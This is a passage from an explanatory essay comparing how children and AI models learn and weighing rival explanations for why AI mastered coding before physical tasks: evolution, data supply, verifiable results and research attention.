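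It is hard to tell how much of a child's knowledge comes from evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain detailed knowledge of every kind of object. It could contain an efficient way of learning and a tendency to look at faces and moving things. Children do seem to learn some basic physics from experience. LeCun notes that most six-month-olds don't yet expect every unsupported object to fall, that many eight-month-olds drop toys from their highchairs over and over, and that ten-month-olds understand that unsupported objects fall. But a brain that matures on a fixed schedule could produce the same sequence. The models in the study by Garrido and colleagues had no evolved knowledge of objects, and one trained on only a week of video still did better than chance.

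### A child hears far fewer words

Measured in words, a language model has far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month. At that rate, a four-year-old has heard at most 48 million words. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words, over 150,000 times as many. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a 20-year-old has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words.

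The BabyLM Challenge is a research contest that tests how much a language model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organizers test its grammar and understanding. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in the first round used a modified network design and beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easy text first, as parents might, but this mostly didn't help.

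Much of a model's usual corpus is therefore unnecessary for learning grammar, which fits what Yu and colleagues found about nouns. But the same 100 million words would contain little chemistry and hardly any Java. The models in the contest also had an advantage over children because they could go through the same text many times.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry in a new category for models trained on both pictures and text beat the organizers' own baseline models. This is limited evidence about whether pictures can make up for missing words, because captioned pictures are a poor imitation of childhood. A child hears "ball" while someone is rolling one toward her.

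In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video from a head camera that a child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of footage they used covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. One network processed the video frames and another processed transcripts of what people said. Training made the two networks' outputs similar for frames and words that occurred together, and different for those that didn't.

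Given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of unfamiliar examples on a plain background, it was right about 35% of the time. Bender and Koller's octopus could not have picked out a coconut, so a small amount of shared sight and speech provides some grounding. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models get more data than they need to generalize.

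The test covered mostly names of visible objects, which are among the easiest words to learn this way. The model also received transcripts, whereas the child had to pick words out of a stream of sound. In a larger project, *The BabyView Dataset*, Long, Xiang and colleagues (2024) collected 493 hours of footage from several children. Models trained on the recordings improved with more data but did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially at vision.

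The child also decided where to look and what to pick up. When she turned a cup over to see what was underneath, the camera recorded the result, but the model had no part in the decision.

### Learning from one's own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton consider this the main thing missing from human data. Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that mastered board games, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to *Learning from experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start a company based on the idea, reportedly with about a billion dollars.

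LeCun wants models to learn from richer data. Silver and Sutton's objection applies even to a perfect recording, because it would show the consequences of somebody else's actions. Suppose a model learns a 100-step task from recordings of experts, and at each step has a 1% chance of doing something no expert did. Its chance of finishing without such a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. In the other 63% of attempts, it reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, and they contain few examples of how to recover from a novice's mistakes. A learner that practices sees what follows from its own mistakes.

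Human records also contain only what people already know. Silver and Sutton argue that models have nearly exhausted these records in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025). They predict that experience will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by practicing with a program that checks every step.

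They also want the score to come from what happens in the world. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already sounds right to her. If she bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, a strange recipe could still score well.

Developers already train language models in this way. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* mentions DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned complex reasoning through reinforcement learning with a simple reward. In coding, models practice against automatic tests, so they learn from their own errors. LeCun makes the same point about programs and proofs, which a computer can run and check. For software, then, the kind of training Silver and Sutton describe was under way when they wrote, and their own example, AlphaProof, is a case of it.

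The reply works less well outside software. Most office work has no automatic test, and even a coding test can't show whether anyone will still use the program in a year. Practice also takes many attempts. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, according to the same comment in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. At an hour each, those games would take more than 4,500 years. A computer can play them far faster, but a robot learning to knead dough has to wait for each loaf to rise.

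Learning from experience hasn't made human records unnecessary. AlphaProof's training began with proofs that people wrote, and when language models practice coding, their first successes still come mostly from pretraining on human-written programs.

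## Why abilities arrived in this order: rival explanations

Language models wrote usable code and fluent essays several years before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Most people would find tidying easier, since nearly every adult can clear a table and few can program. The supply of data is an obvious explanation, because the web has an enormous amount of code and hardly any record of how hands move. But programming is also a recent invention, a computer can check the result, and AI companies have worked on it intensively. Any of these differences from tidying could have produced the same order.

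### Skills that evolution had time to improve

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, quotes Moravec's explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, seeing seems easier than reasoning only because people are much better at it.

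Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, supplies several steps that Moravec left out:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, their strengths would fill 100 terabytes.
2. The genome is far too small to list those strengths. It can describe only how the brain is built, how it learns and a few basic instincts.
3. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds, that makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.
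4. Leading AI models already use more operations than this in training, and far more data. If they also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be better than people at everything.
5. Since they are not, the brain must have better ways of learning some tasks.

Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for old skills that strongly affected survival and reproduction, such as seeing and handling objects. Communication is also old, but he thinks natural selection did little to improve it before humans, because an animal gains little from communicating well with others that communicate badly. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent for natural selection to have improved it much.

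He derives a practical test from this. If selection has worked on a skill for a long time, people should differ little in it. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, while metabolic efficiency never varies that much between people. So the wider the gap between typical people and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should master the task. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, who both worked at the research group Epoch AI, applied this test to chess and furniture assembly. A club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, which by the standard rating formula means the club player would score about one point in 10,000 games. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power to cross that gap, counting better software as extra power. Most people can assemble a flat-pack bookcase, however, and the best are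 not dramatically better than the rest.

Erdil accepts that the test has obvious exceptions. Almost every adult plays tic-tac-toe equally well, because the game is too simple for anyone to get much better at it, yet it is recent and trivial for a computer. It is also hard to compare people with equal training. By adulthood everyone has spent thousands of hours handling objects, but few have spent as long on mathematics, so practice could explain some of why people vary more in mathematics.

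In December 2024, Erdil used the evolutionary theory to predict which work AI would take over relatively early. He listed the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come later. The prediction about software has held up well, but it doesn't test the theory in isolation, because Erdil's version also accounts for data, and he cited GitHub as one reason for putting software early.

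### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan objects that nobody has. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and compare the ratings. He thinks the paradox looks true because AI researchers mostly discuss two of the four possible combinations:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for AI** | Tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Searching the web |
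| **Hard for AI** | Playing soccer | Predicting hit songs or stock prices |

Suppose there are 100 tasks in each box. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then hard for AI, so how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. Now suppose researchers discuss all the tasks in the soccer and web-search boxes, but only one in ten of the others. They then discuss 110 tasks that are easy for people, and 100 of these (91%) are hard for AI, so the choice of tasks alone produces the paradox.

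Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for computers. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which used explicit rules to plan tasks like stacking blocks. These programs worked in closed settings with complete rules and failed outside them. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually list as hard for AI.

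These are good reasons not to treat the paradox as a law about all tasks. But researchers find both coding and tidying a kitchen interesting, so even if Narayanan is right about selection, we still have to explain why models learned to code first.

### Data that accumulates with use

The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others* (2025) illustrates the data explanation by comparing coding with driving. Engineers have worked on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and in 1987 a German team's van drove itself at 96 kilometers an hour. Language models are much newer but advanced faster, which the article attributes to the data available. Some types of accident are so rare that a car company can hardly find examples, while GitHub has at least 28 million public code projects.

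Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, turn the same idea into an economic model. Either people or machines can do each task, and whoever is cheaper does it. A machine's output per unit of machine time on task *i* is

*f*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ^η

where *A*ᵢ is the amount of useful data for the task, *f*ᵢ measures how well the task turns data into ability, and η is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data helps less than the one before. Every unit of output, whether a person or a machine produces it, adds one unit of data about that task. Data about one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues call this a spillover, and it corresponds to transfer between tasks.

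An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An economy has one person, one machine and two tasks, coding and tidying kitchens. If *f* is 1 for both tasks and η is ½, the machine completes √*A* jobs a year. The person completes 10 jobs a year of either kind. Buyers always spend half their money on each task, so the person and the machine earn the same. The machine takes over tidying once it can tidy 10 kitchens a year, as many as the person, which requires 100 units of useful data.

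At the start there are 400 units of data about coding and none about tidying. The machine therefore codes, completing 20 jobs in its first year at the initial rate, and the person tidies. Without a spillover, the person's work produces 10 units of tidying data a year, and the machine is ready after 10 years. Meanwhile the coding data grows at a rate of √*D* a year, where *D* is the current amount, which makes (20 + *t*/2)² units after *t* years. If a share *s* of the coding data is also useful for tidying, then the useful data for tidying is

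*A* = 10*t* + *s* × (20 + *t*/2)²

| Share of coding data that helps with tidying | Years until the machine can tidy | Years if nobody records the person's tidying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Never |
| 1% | 9.4 | 160 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 23 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The last column drops the assumption that all work leaves usable data. This is closer to real kitchens, where people tidy every day and almost nobody records the forces and movements. Spillover could make up for the missing record only if it were large. Web text and images provide a real spillover by improving robots' recognition of objects, but they seem to contribute little to knowing how hard to grip.

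The example also leaves out a price effect. In the full model, σ measures how readily buyers replace one task's output with another's, and the example sets it to 1. If σ is 2, a machine that becomes twice as fast at coding must be about 41% faster at tidying before anyone would use it in the kitchen, because each hour it spends there now means more code left unwritten. Farboodi and colleagues find that stronger spillovers among data-rich tasks can therefore delay automation in the rest of the economy.

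### Where the data model leads

Without data spillovers between tasks, machines eventually do almost everything if σ is at most 1/η. If σ is higher and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, machines spend more and more of their time on the data-rich tasks, and people keep some of the others permanently. But if data can pass from every task to every other, directly or through tasks in between, machines eventually do almost everything whatever the values of σ and η.

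The last stage is very slow. With a fixed number of machines, no spillovers and σ below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

*t*^(−η/(1−η))

Farboodi and colleagues use η = 0.2 in their illustrations, which makes the exponent −¼. Once this pattern sets in, the elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the remaining share to halve. When they also let the economy invest in more machines, output becomes infinite within a finite time. That is impossible in a real economy, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

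The model makes several strong assumptions, including that data never goes out of date, that producers share it for free, and that a machine's productivity grows without limit as data accumulates. The formula for productivity comes from the formula for a language model's prediction penalty, and Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that equating the two is a substantial assumption. They also choose the starting amounts of data instead of measuring them. The model therefore shows only how differences in data could have produced the order we see.

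A case from early 2025 counts against the simplest version of the data explanation and indicates that the kind of data is more informative than the amount. According to Erdil, Claude had been trained on so many walkthroughs of the video game *Pokémon Red* that it could have told a stuck player what to do. Yet it took about 72 hours to get through one of the game's early caves. Barnett reported similar trouble with Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites. It went in circles on pages that a chatbot could probably have explained. Both systems are old, but their training data included plenty of text about these tasks. They probably lacked a record of process, because a walkthrough gives the right route but seldom shows a player noticing that she has walked in a circle.

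### Results that a machine can check

When a program can check results, a developer doesn't have to find example solutions, because the model can generate them. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50. In 1,000 attempts, it produces 20 correct solutions, and a reliable test can pick them out for training with almost no extra work. But if the test also accepts 5% of the wrong attempts, the developer rewards 69 attempts, of which 49, or about 71%, are wrong. Fairly good tests exist for code, but a program can't easily determine from a photograph of a kitchen whether the plates in the cupboard are clean.

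This explanation ranks jobs differently from one based on text. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index rates how easily a model could practice a task in software. It puts power plant operators above the median and musicians below it. Eloundou's measure of time saved does the reverse.

An operator chooses among a limited set of actions. If she opens a valve and the pressure rises too far, a simulator can record a failure without human judgment. A language model can help a musician with lyrics, chords or a grant application, but listeners disagree about whether a song is good. Part of the gap between the rankings exists because physical tasks score zero, and a musician also has to play an instrument.

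The two measures disagree in this way on occupations that account for 8.7% of the 93.7 million American positions in the comparison. The rankings don't strictly contradict each other, because one measures how much language models can help and the other measures how much further training could add. A power plant operator could get little help from today's chatbots, yet a future model could learn the job quickly.

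Easy checking and plentiful data are also hard to separate as explanations. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that a task with easily checked results generates more data per unit of output, which in their model means a higher *f*. If so, easy checking is one reason data is plentiful. It is still useful to distinguish data already on the web from data a developer can generate by having a model practice, because only the first kind depends on what people chose to write down.

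### Where researchers put their effort

Models may also be good at coding because researchers have spent so much time on it. Wan and colleagues report that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs. They cite *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) for both figures. The March 2026 version of that study puts computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of employment, so the share of jobs evidently depends on which ones are counted. The share of benchmarking effort is about 5 times the higher job figure and 11 times the lower one.

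Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 to fields of work in O*NET. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers also had a language model classify each job task as digital or physical. Several fields were mostly digital but almost absent from the benchmarks.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
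|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks can affect what models learn, because developers use them to choose what to train on and to see whether a change has helped. Developers are less likely to address a weakness in contract law that no test reveals than a drop in a well-known coding score. But a count of benchmark tasks is a rough measure of effort, because it leaves out the money companies spend on training and the tests they keep private. The study also covers mainly digital agents and lists only two physical benchmarks, so it can't show that roboticists have had too little support.

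Effort may also follow success, since researchers like to work on problems where they can make progress. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because benchmark developers favor tasks that are easy to describe and check. Attention would then result partly from verifiability, as data does.

### Tasks on which the explanations disagree

All four explanations predict that models learn coding before tidying, so we can't use that comparison to choose between them. The table lists tasks for which two explanations make different predictions.

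| Task | Should come early according to | Should come late according to |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Data supply | Evolution |
| Walking | Verifiability | Evolution |
| Driving | Attention | Evolution |
| Writing essays | Data supply | Verifiability |
| Legal work | Data supply | Attention |
| Operating a power plant | Verifiability | Attention |

Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, about a decade before chatbots wrote fluent essays. Moravec's reasoning implies the opposite order, because sight is far older than language. Narayanan points out that people used to cite vision as an example of Moravec's paradox and stopped after this breakthrough. The data explanation fits better, because photographs were abundant. But the web also had plenty of text in 2012, so data alone doesn't explain why essays took longer. Narayanan attributes the timing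 of the vision breakthrough to graphics processors, and limited computing power probably delayed fluent text as well.

Animals walked long before any of them had skilled hands, so if the evolutionary explanation is right, walking should be at least as hard for robots as folding a shirt. Yet robots walk better than they fold, because a simulator can reproduce walking well enough to score millions of attempts. This is good evidence that plentiful, accurate practice can make up for the difficulty of matching a skill that evolved long ago. Senior management would be a test with the predictions reversed. Erdil expects early progress there because executives differ so much in ability, whereas Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index gives executives the lowest score of any level of seniority. Management makes up 1.4% of benchmark examples, so there is little evidence yet about which is right.

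Companies have invested billions of dollars in self-driving cars, and Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. If that attention were enough, the cars should have arrived much sooner. The delay fits Erdil's claim that jobs with high demands on perception are hard to automate, but the shortage of data on rare accidents explains it equally well. Self-driving cars now carry passengers in some places, and Narayanan considers them much safer than human drivers.

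Essays were among the first things language models wrote well, even though no program can reliably tell a good essay from a mediocre one. The data explanation clearly accounts for this better than the checking explanation does. But checking can become more important later, as when GPT-5.4 mastered Whitespace, a rare programming language, only once it could run its programs and correct them. Even then, it relied on what it had learned from the abundant text in other programming languages.

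If the amount of available text determined the order, models would have become good at legal work early, but they did poorly on it both in the study by Mertens and colleagues and on GDPx. The cause could be a lack of legal benchmarks or, as Narayanan favors, a lack of automatic checks. A chess program can play millions of games and have each result scored at once, but no one can give a model immediate and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

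A power plant operator's work is easy to check, but it seems to get far less attention than coding. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their scores with other exposure measures and with data on pay and seniority, but they leave a comparison with actual automation for later work. A developer could run a more direct test by training a model in a simulated control room. If a modest effort produced a competent operator, lack of attention would probably explain why it hadn't happened before. If the model still failed after extensive practice, easily checked results would be less of an advantage than the index implies.
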